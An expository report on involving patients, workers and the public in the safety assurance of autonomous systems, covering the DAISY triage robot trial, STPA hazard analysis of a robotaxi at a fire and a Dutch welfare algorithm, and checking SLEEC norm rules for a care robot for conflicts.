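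According to the trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), 156 patients took part in a later trial in the working emergency department at Scarborough Hospital between February 2025 and March 2026. Each used DAISY in a private cubicle with a researcher present, answered five questions about the experience, and went back to the same place in the normal queue. The investigators planned to compare DAISY's reports with clinicians' recorded opinions.

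Patients kept their places in the queue, which protected them from DAISY's mistakes but also means the trial cannot show whether DAISY shortens waits or improves health. The hospital had posted no results when it last updated the entry, in April 2026.

Studies of similar systems do not supply the missing evidence. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults, the models scored 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, given one patient who becomes critically ill and one who does not, the model gives the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that this score, though good, does not establish better outcomes for patients.

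It is also unclear what the interviews changed. A follow-up doctoral project aims to let DAISY consider a patient's cough and complexion, which fits the practitioners' worry about people who look ill but have normal measurements, but the university does not credit the interviews with the idea. The trial version still worked only in English. Staff will help anyone who cannot use the robot or would rather talk to a person, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Scarborough Hospital welcomes 'Daisy' the robot to help improve patient care* (2025).

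### Who chooses the stakeholders

The developer or the research team usually chooses which stakeholders take part. One method is to list everyone who builds, runs, uses or repairs the system over its life. This finds direct stakeholders reliably but tends to miss bystanders. Starting from the possible losses is a better way to find them. For each loss, the team asks who would suffer it, who might notice it coming and who would have to deal with the consequences. If the loss is that a very sick patient waits too long, the list includes relatives in the waiting room and the receptionist.

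A study's purpose also affects which stakeholders take part. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's public register of algorithms through one entry, a tool used in welfare decisions. They chose municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups for their expertise in governance and their understanding of the effects on citizens. They reasonably left out the tool's developers because the register was their main subject, but a study of why the tool makes errors would have involved different people.

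In the DAISY trial, reception staff could identify possible participants, a researcher screened them, and the investigators excluded anybody they considered too unwell or unable to comply. Patients also had to be able to operate the system, alone or with their own carer's help. Some exclusions are plainly right, such as those of patients who need resuscitation, but these criteria also exclude many of the people the twenty public participants were most worried about.

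This limits what a high approval rating would mean. Suppose 60% of arriving patients qualify for a trial like this, and 90% of those find the robot acceptable. Acceptance among all patients could then range from 54%, if everyone excluded would reject the robot (0.6 × 0.9), to 94%, if everyone excluded would accept it (0.54 + 0.4). Recruiting more participants in the same way would not narrow this range.

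### Degrees of participation

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation, based on her knowledge of federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. It has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people while trying to win them over or correct them. Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism and the top three citizen power. Applied to the distance that a care robot keeps from residents, the upper six look like this:

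- Informing. The manufacturer tells residents that the robot will stay half a metre away.
- Consultation. It asks them what distance they would like, then decides for itself.
- Placation. It gives two residents seats on an advisory board, whose advice it may ignore.
- Partnership. The manufacturer and a residents' committee have to agree on the distance.
- Delegated power. The committee sets the distance, within limits the manufacturer has accepted.
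- Citizen control. The residents run the whole robot programme and hire the manufacturer.

In 2023, Delgado and colleagues proposed a shorter scale for AI projects. It runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the work.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, instead sort participation by the kind of relationship, into work, consultation and justice. Justice here means a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. Work includes labelling images for pay, but also supplying traffic data to a map through one's phone. Birhane and colleagues disagree about the second example, because they think people must know they are participating. Their view seems better suited to assurance, because a pedestrian filmed by a driverless car may help to train it without having had a chance to object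 to anything.

DAISY's contributors had very different amounts of say, so describing it as "developed with clinicians and patients" is accurate but tells the reader very little about who could have rejected a decision. The clinicians on the team wrote rules and ran the trial, so they shared in the decisions. The team consulted the nine practitioners and the twenty members of the public. The 156 patients were research participants with full control over one decision, which was whether and when to stop taking part. According to the trial's registry entry, patient and public involvement also informed the trial's design, but the entry doesn't state how many people took part or what they changed.

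It makes more sense to choose a level of participation for each decision than one for the whole project, because a higher level is not always better. Few patients would want a vote on the pulse rate that counts as a warning sign of meningitis, but most would want the final say on whether a robot examines them. Birhane and colleagues found no consensus on the standards a participatory exercise should meet, though they suggest looking at how long it lasts, whether both sides benefit and whether it gives participants any power.

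### Whether consultation gives legitimacy without power

A developer can consult people, ignore what they say, and then cite the consultation as proof of public support. Sloane and colleagues warn against this, which they call "participation-washing". They describe cities that require participation workshops before granting planning approval, where the experts may hold the workshop and then ignore it. Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe much older cases, such as British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruling through local chiefs, which made their rule look like self-government. They also quote Arnstein, who called participation that does not redistribute power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

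How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the consultation. If the purpose is to find hazards, people can be very useful without having any power. The twin's warning about mixed-up records is equally useful whether or not the twin gets a vote. If the purpose is to show that the remaining risk is acceptable to those who bear it, the objection is nearly decisive, because people who could not have refused have not accepted anything. Citing their attendance as acceptance in a safety case is therefore a bad argument.

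Timing is a fairly easy way to check which aim a consultation can serve. According to the Health Research Authority's *DAISY* summary, a research ethics committee gave the DAISY trial a favourable opinion in June 2024, and interviews with the public began that September. The interviews came too late to shape the plan that the committee had approved, though they could still inform later versions. The interviewers wanted to influence policy on medical AI in general, so the timing is not a fault in their work, but it would be fair to criticise anyone who used the interviews to show that the public had approved the trial.

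One common response is to pay participants. Sloane and colleagues argue that users who improve a system are working for its owner, who should ask for their consent and offer them both an alternative and compensation. Payment also changes who can attend, because care workers on hourly wages, unlike salaried professionals, lose money by going to an afternoon workshop. But a company can ignore a paid panel as easily as an unpaid one, and people may hesitate to criticise whoever is paying them. Having a research funder or public body pay instead would help reduce that hesitation.

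Developers could also publish, alongside the safety case, what they did about each concern and why. The DAISY team might have listed "add other languages" and explained why the trial used only English. This takes little effort, and although it gives participants no extra power, it lets readers see when developers have ignored them.

Participants have the most say when they share in the decision itself, but this is also the hardest arrangement to obtain. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can offer it, and describe "design justice" in a corporate setting as almost an oxymoron. That may be too pessimistic, since a hospital could refuse to buy a robot until its patients' council agreed. But the Scandinavian workers had unions to bargain for them and did not have to rely on a manufacturer's goodwill. Participants will probably have the most influence where a union, a large customer or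 the law backs them.

### Whether lay participation is too slow, unrepresentative or easy to capture

Other critics think outsiders already get too much say. Participation takes time, the people who take part may differ from those who don't, and organised groups may use the process for their own ends.

The complaint about time has some support, as the University of York reports that getting ethics approval for each stage of DAISY that involved people took significant effort and time, even for interviews and questionnaires. The nine interviews themselves took up to an hour each. Delay matters more when the system would prevent harm. If a system would prevent two serious injuries a month, delaying it three months for extra consultation would allow six injuries, so the consultation would need to bring a benefit at least as large as preventing them. Teams can avoid much of this delay by consulting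 people while the engineering is still going on.

Costs also grow as a product is sold in more places. Sloane and colleagues point out that companies may pay for consultation early on and then expect to sell the product everywhere without paying for more. One of the nine practitioners said that trial data has to be specific to the place, because people in another country may report their symptoms differently. A developer that has consulted people in Scarborough, for example, should therefore budget for another consultation if it wants to sell to a hospital in Lagos.

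Whether a small group is too unrepresentative depends on what the team wants from it. If a share p of patients has a particular need, the chance that a random group of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one patient in twenty has a particular need, a randomly chosen group of nine has a 37% chance of including someone with it, and a group of twenty has a 64% chance. Reaching 95% takes 59 people, whereas a team that deliberately invites someone with the need has to invite only one. It therefore made sense for Townsend and colleagues to choose their twenty public participants for variety, because a team needs a varied sample to find out what could go wrong. Their percentages can't be read as public opinion, since estimating how common a view is requires a large random sample. For example, fifteen of the twenty worried about unequal access, but the researchers had deliberately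 looked for people at risk of it.

Capture by organised groups is a more serious worry, because they have staff who can attend every meeting, and most passengers and patients do not. A drivers' union might exaggerate the dangers of driverless taxis to protect its members' jobs. A manufacturer might play them down, and Birhane and colleagues observe that industry already has a heavy influence on the calls for participation in AI. Random selection helps because no organisation can choose who is selected, although people who are new to a subject still depend on whoever briefs them. Developers can also ask participants to declare their interests, and can check factual claims whoever makes them. For example, if the union reports that a taxi blocked an ambulance, the company can look at the recording.

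Professionals can also be too close to a system. Clinicians on the project team wrote DAISY's rules, invented the patients used to test it and marked its answers. They may have done this scrupulously, but if they forgot a condition when writing the rules, they could also forget it when writing the test. The hospital trial is a better check, provided the clinicians whose opinions it uses did not help write the rules.

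Involving intermediaries partly addresses all three complaints. De Troya and colleagues argue that people can tell when a system has harmed them without technical or legal knowledge, but often need such knowledge to make their case. They therefore suggest involving organisations that already act for those people, alongside or instead of the people themselves. A charity for people with dementia, for example, can read a long safety case and keep asking about promises the manufacturer made last year.

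But an intermediary mostly hears from people who get in touch, and it has its own funders and campaigns. Before relying on one, a developer should find out how it learns what its members think and whether they can replace its leaders. Intermediaries also convey some knowledge poorly. The charity's staff could review the care robot's safety case, but the team would still need to watch residents take a cup from the robot's hand.

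## Identifying harms with people outside the engineering team

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. If nobody thinks of a hazard at this stage, the engineers probably won't write a requirement or run a test for it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a promising method for involving people outside engineering, because it treats workers, managers and regulators as parts of the system along with the machine.

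Older methods mostly identify components that break, while STPA also identifies components that work as intended but interact badly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the cars disabled themselves, although no part of them had failed, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

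### The four steps, applied to a taxi at a fire

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where a shop is on fire. The case is realistic. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody could show that any of them had hurt a person.

The analysis starts with losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest finding out what each stakeholder values and then writing down the loss of it. A taxi company working alone might list the first two losses below, and a fire officer would add the third:

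- L1: The taxi injures somebody in a collision.
- L2: The taxi damages itself or other property.
- L3: The fire crew reaches somebody too late.

The analyst then names the hazards and links each one to the losses it can cause. "The taxi comes too close to a person or object" can lead to L1 and L2, while "the taxi blocks the crew's access to the fire" can lead to L3. Reversing a hazard gives a design constraint, such as "the taxi must not block the crew's access to the fire". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards at first and adding detail later.

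Step two is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The taxi's brakes and steering are at the bottom, with the driving software above them, then a remote assistant who works for the company, then the company's managers, then the regulator. If L3 is on the list, the fire officer belongs on the diagram too. The officer can see that the taxi is in the way but has no reliable way to command it, and the remote assistant who can command it does not know where the crew needs to go.

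In step three, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. The answers for the software's command to stop and wait might look like this.

| How the command could be unsafe | What happens at the fire | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The software never gives it | The taxi drives on and hits a firefighter | L1 |
| The software gives it too late | The taxi runs over a hose and cuts off the water | L2, L3 |
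| The software gives it in the wrong place | The taxi stops in front of the hydrant | L3 |
| The software keeps it in force too long | The taxi stays put after the officer waves it on | L3 |

Step four is to build loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur. A controller acts on a process model, its picture of the situation, and bad feedback can make that picture wrong. In slides introducing the method, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, producing a false touchdown signal. The computer switched off the thruster in mid-air, and the craft crashed. At the fire, the taxi's software might mistake the stationary fire engine for the back of a traffic queue and wait for it to clear. The remote assistant sees a waiting taxi with no fault and attends to another taxi.

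Scenarios also cover good commands that have no effect. For example, the assistant might tell the taxi to reverse, but the taxi does not move because a firefighter is standing behind it. To address this, the company could give fire crews a direct line to the assistant or a way to move the taxi by hand.

### How the list of losses limits the analysis

Everything in an STPA has to trace back to a loss. Without L3, the last two rows of the table disappear, along with the fire officer's place on the diagram and the scenario about the traffic queue. The analysis could even make the problem worse, because stopping is the usual way to prevent L1 and L2, and a team that considered only those two might design a taxi that stops more readily at fires.

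The handbook's example of a loss, "loss of life or injury to people", is broad enough to include somebody trapped in the shop, but a team used to thinking about crashes may read it more narrowly.

Leveson and Thomas partly guard against this by letting analysts revise the early steps later and asking them to record any losses they deliberately leave out, which gives an outsider something specific to object to. They also say that the stakeholders must choose the losses, but that management, government regulations or customers may define them, and these do not necessarily represent the interests of the person who lives above the shop.

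The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, for much less time and money. Leveson developed STPA, so independent tests are useful. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports an experiment in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA and two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements but took the longest. The experiment compared methods, so it doesn't show who should take part in the analysis.

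### The TU Delft mapping study

De Troya and colleagues at TU Delft brought outsiders into step two. Their Dutch welfare tool, Avola, is a rule engine that applies welfare law to an applicant's details and does not learn from data. It is not an autonomous system, because it advises a caseworker, who makes the decision. The city lists it as high risk in a public register of 18 algorithms in use.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three of them in algorithm governance and one as the manager responsible for Avola. Two worked for municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. The other two came from civil society groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The researchers first interviewed the city staff and drew a preliminary map of the control structure, based mainly on the register. They then held a brainstorming workshop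 on the register with the other four.

Six of the eight, two from each type of organisation, then corrected and extended this map. City staff and outsiders attended separate three-hour workshops. Each began with a 20-minute presentation of an STPA of a different welfare system. Participants then spent 40 minutes alone with a large paper copy of the map and a worksheet of 11 questions, such as where they would place themselves on the map and what was missing from it. They spent another 40 minutes comparing notes and adding to their maps, and the researchers merged the six maps into one.

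The groups added quite different things:

- City staff filled in the politics. They explained that the aldermen, who are senior city politicians, commission both Avola and the register, and rely on risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system.
- Civil society staff added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They asked who had carried out the risk assessments, and whether these still applied to the current version of the software. They also doubted that ordinary citizens would use freedom of information requests.
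- Ombudsman staff added youth support organisations and counsellors whom citizens could ask for help. Otherwise they mostly asked questions, such as whether citizens know which of their data the city uses.

The ombudsman staff added the least, and de Troya and colleagues think this was probably because mapping did not suit their way of working. One staff member said, "our work is more about the human interest". The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

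Counting additions to a map probably undervalues the ombudsman staff's contribution. One staff member suggested that Avola's check of official records might fail because the records were out of date, and the researchers built their first loss scenario on this suggestion. The staff might also have contributed more to step one, identifying what people stand to lose.

### What the welfare analysis found

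The researchers carried out the full STPA themselves. They described four linked scenarios, none of which they observed in practice:

1. Avola works from out-of-date records and recommends refusing an applicant who qualifies. The caseworker trusts the tool because it simply applies the law, and approves the refusal.
2. The applicant complains, and staff treat the complaint as an isolated case. Nobody looks for patterns across complaints, so the developer never corrects the error.
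3. The applicant goes to the ombudsman, who asks how Avola applies the law. The city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" but not what they involve, so the ombudsman cannot answer the applicant properly.
4. A civil society group considers going to court but has no evidence of wrongdoing. Where the same assessment asks about error measures, the city's answer is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

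According to de Troya and colleagues, the register alone would not have revealed that an eligible person could lose benefits, that the system's performance could get worse, or that people could be unable to contest a wrong decision. The paper's summary calls these dangers hazards, but its analysis treats them as losses. The register did record that caseworkers make the final decision. As one of the civil society staff noted, it could not show the conditions under which they decide, and a caseworker short of time may find it easier to agree with Avola than to justify disagreeing.

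The study is good evidence that the register contained too little information to support a safety analysis. It is weaker evidence that participation finds hazards that engineers miss, because the researchers compared their results with a short public document and not with the work of an engineering team. The city had also given them the full rights assessment, which was not readily available to the public. Two of the findings, the vague "legal tests" and the missing error figures, came from that assessment, and an engineer could have found both by reading it, without a workshop. Participants did raise the out-of-date records and some of the questions about complaints.

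Only two people from each type of organisation took part, so the differences between groups could also be differences between individuals. No welfare applicants, caseworkers or developers of the tool took part. The participants worked only on the map, so the researchers had the final say on the losses. The study did not measure whether the city changed anything afterwards, or whether fewer people wrongly lost benefits.

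*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. For one, a text-to-image system, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop for 15 people, including artists who use such systems. The lead author then carried out the STPA steps, and the co-authors reviewed the results.

### From hazards to changed requirements

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* goes further than the Delft study by showing how the analysis changed a specification. The robot, MammoBot, uses two arms to hold the patient in position during a breast X-ray, which radiographers cannot do themselves because of the radiation.

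While the team was mapping the procedure, representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, described the difficulties that people with limited mobility might have. Their advice led the team to add comfort checks and points where the patient can speak up.

The engineers then went through the procedure step by step with radiographers and legal experts, asking what would happen if each action were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. A separate STPA covered human mistakes and distinguished between radiographers and patients. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking the safety margins, while a patient might not mention that something hurts. Training would do little to prevent patients' mistakes, because they would encounter the robot only once every three years.

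The analyses led the team to tighten all 19 of the project's original requirements and add eight more. For example, the robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within a second, which could mean obeying a hurried command while the patient was still moving. The revised requirement allows the robot to act only once the patient is ready and in a valid position. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

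The paper does not show how many of these changes depended on people outside engineering. It traces each change to a method of analysis, not to a person, and does not list the patient representatives among those who went through the deviations. Its severity scale has only one level for non-physical harm, "Annoyance", which does not fit a patient who becomes deeply distressed. The team wants patients and clinicians to help expand the scale, and describes the results as inputs to later testing, not evidence of assured safety.

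*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) first consulted people with mobility disabilities and roboticists separately, then paired them to design robots for pavements. The disabled participants considered current designs inaccessible. The roboticists agreed that early involvement was the only solution, but said that developers may lack the resources for it or prefer to fix accessibility after someone has had a problem. The pairs proposed features such as fetching groceries, but a design workshop cannot show whether the resulting robot would be safer.

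### Whether mixed groups find more hazards

None of the studies above compares engineers working alone with a mixed group on the same system. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Two groups looked for ethical hazards in the same three functions of a care robot: reminding the user to take medication, offering a video call if the user seems lonely, and suggesting stretches after a period of stillness. One group was five university researchers with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, and the other was thirteen school pupils aged 13 to 17. Both used prompts such as "what if this happened earlier than the user expects?"

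Both groups realised that the robot might not respect cultures that value stillness or silence, but the pupils got there faster. Between them, the groups also found three hazards that are not in BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics:

- Erosion of confidence, where the robot's prompts make users doubt their own feelings.
- Lack of associative control, where users come to see socialising as a cure for a problem.
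- Cultural flattening, where users lose touch with their own culture because the robot keeps prompting them to behave differently.

The paper doesn't say which group found which hazard, but a companion paper, *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025), reports the researchers' workshop separately and credits it with the first two. It doesn't list cultural flattening, which the pupils later named as a hazard they might have missed without the prompts, so that one probably came from the school. If so, the researchers found most of the new hazards and the pupils added one.

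The workshops were too small and too different from each other to establish this result. The groups used different robots and ran out of time before trying all the prompts. Some of the researchers were not engineers, and the pupils were not typical users of a care robot.

Even a larger study would need to allow for chance. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that researchers have found low reliability in some healthcare methods, so two similar teams may produce different lists. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, and any competent team has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of other teams. One team of engineers will find 24 on average, and a second will find about ten of the 16 that the first missed (0.6 × 16 = 9.6). So if a mixed group adds ten hazards to an engineering team's list, its lawyers and patients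 may have contributed nothing beyond what a second team of engineers would have found.

In a fair test, several engineering teams and several mixed teams would list hazards from the same system description in the same amount of time. Judges who did not know who had written each list would then score the lists, preferably on the severity of the hazards as well as their number.

Some evidence suggests that a mix of backgrounds does not automatically help. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) had teams play a game about security decisions and compared the results by the members' backgrounds. No subgroup did significantly better or worse than average. However, the players chose which defences to buy, which is a different task from noticing that a hazard is missing from a list.

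Users and experts seem to notice different harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compared a list of AI harms drawn from Reddit posts with lists written by experts. The posts included grief after a company shut down an AI companion, which had no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists. The expert lists better covered harms to society, such as concentration of power, because more than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. Similarly, a welfare applicant might report a wrongful refusal but be unable to see that nobody was checking complaints for patterns. The posts mostly concern products already in use, so they do not show that users could have predicted these harms.

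Outsiders may also be more willing to mention a hazard that insiders already know about. *Use of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) for Risk Analysis* looked for ways that drug treatment of lung cancer patients could go wrong. Its team included only medical staff because the researchers thought patients lacked the expertise. They admitted that some staff might avoid criticising how their own hospital was run, which could have biased the results. A patient has no job there to protect, but may still hesitate to criticise the people providing the treatment.

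## Turning social and legal norms into rules a machine can be checked against

A workshop might conclude that a care robot should respect its user's autonomy, but engineers can't test a robot against that principle. They need a more specific rule, such as "do not call an ambulance if the user says no". Somebody then has to decide how long the refusal lasts and what the robot should do if the user is unconscious.

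A SLEEC rule expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm in a form that software can check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for writing such rules and building a machine that obeys them, with the ALMI care robot as an example. The process starts from published principles and laws, which for ALMI include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the European Union's AI Act and data protection regulation, and guidance from British bodies such as the Care Quality Commission.

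### The five stages

| Stage | What goes in | Who takes part | What comes out | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | The robot's mission and hardware, plus the principles and laws | Developers and, for ALMI, potential users and their carers | A plain-language list of what the robot can sense and do, with example uses | The robot needs an ability that nobody can build or afford |
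| 2. Elicitation | The capabilities and the principles | Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users | A set of SLEEC rules, with reasons for each | The stakeholders cannot agree, or no stable combination of abilities and rules exists |
| 3. Well-formedness checking | The rules, plus lists of what the robot must be able to do and must never do | Analysts, who run the tools, and stakeholders, who settle the faults | A corrected set of rules | Fixing the faults would leave the robot useless |
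| 4. Implementation | The corrected rules | Engineers | A trained robot, with guards in its software that apply the rules as it runs | The hardware cannot support the rules |
| 5. Verification | The rules and a model of the robot's design | Engineers | A proof that the model obeys the rules, or a sequence of events in which it breaks one | The design still breaks a rule after revision |

Calinescu and colleagues mostly give reasons for halting the whole process, so the last column puts some of those reasons at the stage where they seem most likely to arise. A team that gets stuck can return to an earlier stage, and it cancels the robot only if that fails too. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a good outcome because it keeps a machine that would violate people's norms out of use. That seems right, but they don't say who could make a company cancel a robot it has already paid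 to develop.

### From a principle to a rule

The list of capabilities from stage 1 contains events and measures. An event happens at a moment, such as `HumanOnFloor` or `SmokeDetectorAlarm`. A measure is a value the robot can look up when it needs to, such as `humanAssents`, which records whether the user agrees to a call for help.

Principles can add to the list of capabilities the robot needs. Its cooking task originally required it to fetch ingredients and remind the user of each step. Later work on norms suggested that it should also be able to check whether the user is busy and, if so, delay telling them that it is time to eat. Capabilities can also require new norms. A camera raises questions about visitors' privacy, and a robot that can recognise that somebody is unwell arguably has to be able to fetch help.

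In stage 2 the participants look for a proxy, meaning something concrete that can stand in for an abstract principle. For autonomy, the steps are:

1. The principle is that people should make their own decisions.
2. The proxy is getting the user's assent before calling for help.
3. The matching capability is `humanAssents`, which relies on speech recognition.
4. The rule tells the robot to call for help after a fall, "unless (not humanAssents)".

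The complete rule has four parts:

| Part | In the rule about falls | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| when | `HumanOnFloor` | The robot detects somebody on the floor |
| then, within | `CallEmergencySupport`, 4 minutes | It must call for help before the time runs out |
| unless | `not humanAssents` | The exception: the user has not agreed |
| then, within | `not CallEmergencySupport`, 4 minutes | In that case, it must not call during this time |

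The proxy captures only part of the principle. A user with a cognitive impairment might say no because she is embarrassed or has misunderstood the question, and the robot will treat her answer as a considered refusal. The condition `not humanAssents` is also true when the user says nothing.

The word "unless" needs care too. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is anywhere else, but does not rule out her joining remotely from Rome. Similarly, "open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot from opening them when the user is undressed. To protect the user's privacy, the rule must add "in which case keep them closed".

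Exceptions can also have exceptions. In a standard example, the robot keeps the curtains closed for an undressed user unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard and colleagues translate this into three ordinary if-then statements about a user who has asked for the curtains to be opened:

- If she is dressed, open them.
- If she is undressed and not highly distressed, keep them closed and tell her why.
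- If she is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

### The faults that tools can find

Rules written by a lawyer, a psychologist and an engineer may each be sensible but not work together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the main faults:

- Conflict. The robot cannot obey one rule without breaking another, either whenever the rule applies or only in particular situations.
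- Redundancy. Removing a rule would not change what the robot may do. For example, a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes is redundant if other rules already make the robot open them within 20. If somebody later changes the 20 to 40, the rule matters again.
- Insufficiency. The rules allow something that the stakeholders wanted to prevent, as the incomplete curtain rule does.
- Over-restriction. The rules forbid something that the robot is meant to do. Suppose it must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall, and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It will be gone after 25 minutes at most, so it cannot stay with a fallen user for half an hour.

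Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs someone to specify what the robot must never do and what it must always be able to do. It cannot check for a concern that nobody mentions, just as a hazard analysis cannot trace a hazard to a loss that nobody listed.

The SLEEC-TK tool compares rules in pairs, while the LEGOS-SLEEC tool translates the whole set into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies every rule at once. If none exists, it highlights the clauses responsible.

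Rules need to be checked as a whole set because a conflict may involve more than two of them. Suppose a robot has to call a carer within five minutes of a fall, unlock the front door within five minutes of calling, and keep the door locked for ten minutes after the fall. The first two rules require it to unlock the door within ten minutes of the fall, but the third forbids this, so every fall leads to a broken rule. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives an abstract version of this example, with hours instead of minutes.

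### A fire alarm after a refused call

ALMI also has the rule "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes", which can conflict with the rule about falls. If somebody falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off, the smoke alarm rule requires the robot to call for help, but the fall rule forbids it because the person refused.

Whether the conflict is unavoidable depends on the timing. Let d be the time allowed for the fire call, which is 2 minutes, and let D be the length of the ban on calling. The fall and the refusal happen at minute 0, and the alarm sounds t minutes later. The robot has to call between t and t + d, but may not call until D. As Feng and colleagues define these periods, both include their end points, so no permitted moment for the call remains if

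t + d ≤ D, which means t ≤ D − d

Since t cannot be negative here, this can happen only if the ban's length, D, is at least as long as the response window, d.

Calinescu and colleagues give two different lengths for the ban. It is 4 minutes in their table of rules, but 3 minutes where they explain how to fix the conflict. Their revised rule has a ban of 1 minute. The formula gives these results:

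| Length of the ban (D) | When the alarm must sound for the conflict to be unavoidable | Longest the ban can delay the fire call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Up to 2 minutes after the fall | 4 minutes |
| 3 minutes | Up to 1 minute after the fall | 3 minutes |
| 2 minutes | At the same moment as the fall | 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | Never, if the alarm follows the fall | 1 minute |

The paper describes the conflict as arising when the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. That condition is too broad, whichever length the ban has. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5 to call, and even the longer ban ends at minute 4, so the robot can follow both rules.

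The 1-minute ban fixes the conflict only if the alarm follows the fall. If the alarm sounds first and the robot does not call immediately, the user could trip 90 seconds later while hurrying out of the kitchen and refuse help. Only 30 seconds would then remain for the fire call, and the new ban would cover all of them. A shorter ban makes this conflict less likely but cannot eliminate it. The simplest remedy is for the robot to call as soon as it hears the alarm, which the fire rule allows but does not require. Feng and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind between two rules about curtains.

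The conflict could also return if the robot registers `HumanOnFloor` again every minute while the user lies there refusing help. Each detection would start another 1-minute ban, and together the bans could cover the whole response window.

The same rule about falls is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call during the four minutes when she might need it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by adding a measure called `userResponsive`, so that the ban applies only if the user is responsive and has not assented. The robot then has to be able to tell whether the user is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer, so the team has to return to stage 1.

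### Shortening the ban or letting fire override it

Shortening the ban is the easier change because it alters one number, but it also weakens the user's refusal when there is no fire. After a minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling an ambulance against her wishes.

The alternative is to keep the 4-minute ban and let a fire alarm override it. The robot would then still respect a refusal for the full 4 minutes after an ordinary fall, but could report a fire immediately. However, a false alarm would trigger an unwanted call, and false alarms are fairly likely because the robot helps with cooking.

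An override is also harder to write. In Feng and colleagues' semantics, the robot checks an exception when the triggering event happens, here the fall, so adding "unless the smoke alarm is sounding" to the fall rule would not cancel a ban that had begun before the alarm. The robot needs a separate instruction that fire takes priority over refusal. Calinescu and colleagues include such a priority when they describe the robot's software in stage 4, even though they had already shortened the ban to 1 minute. But none of their written rules states it, so stakeholders who approved the rules would not have seen it.

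The override seems better. Refusing help after a fall mainly affects the person who fell, but a fire in her kitchen also threatens the people upstairs, and she should not be able to refuse help on their behalf. The team could also split `CallEmergencySupport`, which currently covers both falls and fires, so that the robot could alert the fire brigade without also summoning medical help against her wishes.

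An engineer can show that D is at least d, but this does not determine how long a refusal should count. Potential users should have the most say in that, ideally before anyone has fallen, and each could choose her own setting. A fire officer and the neighbours have a better claim to a say in the override, and a lawyer should check whether the robot may ignore a refusal at all. Calinescu and colleagues want the relevant stakeholders to resolve such faults together, but they present the 1-minute ban only as one possible solution and do not report anyone's views on it.

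### Whether the tools help people write better rules

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight participants together wrote 233 rules. Two were engineers, and the others came from medicine, law, psychology, philosophy, ethics and safety analysis. The first version of the tool helped to identify 40 faults.

A year earlier, Feng and colleagues had described what appears to be the same study, with 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI and DAISY. But their summary reports 62 faults, while their results table adds up to 68 genuine faults and six false alarms. Neither paper explains the difference. Depending on the count, the tool found between 17 and 29 faults per 100 rules, so neither figure is a reliable fault rate.

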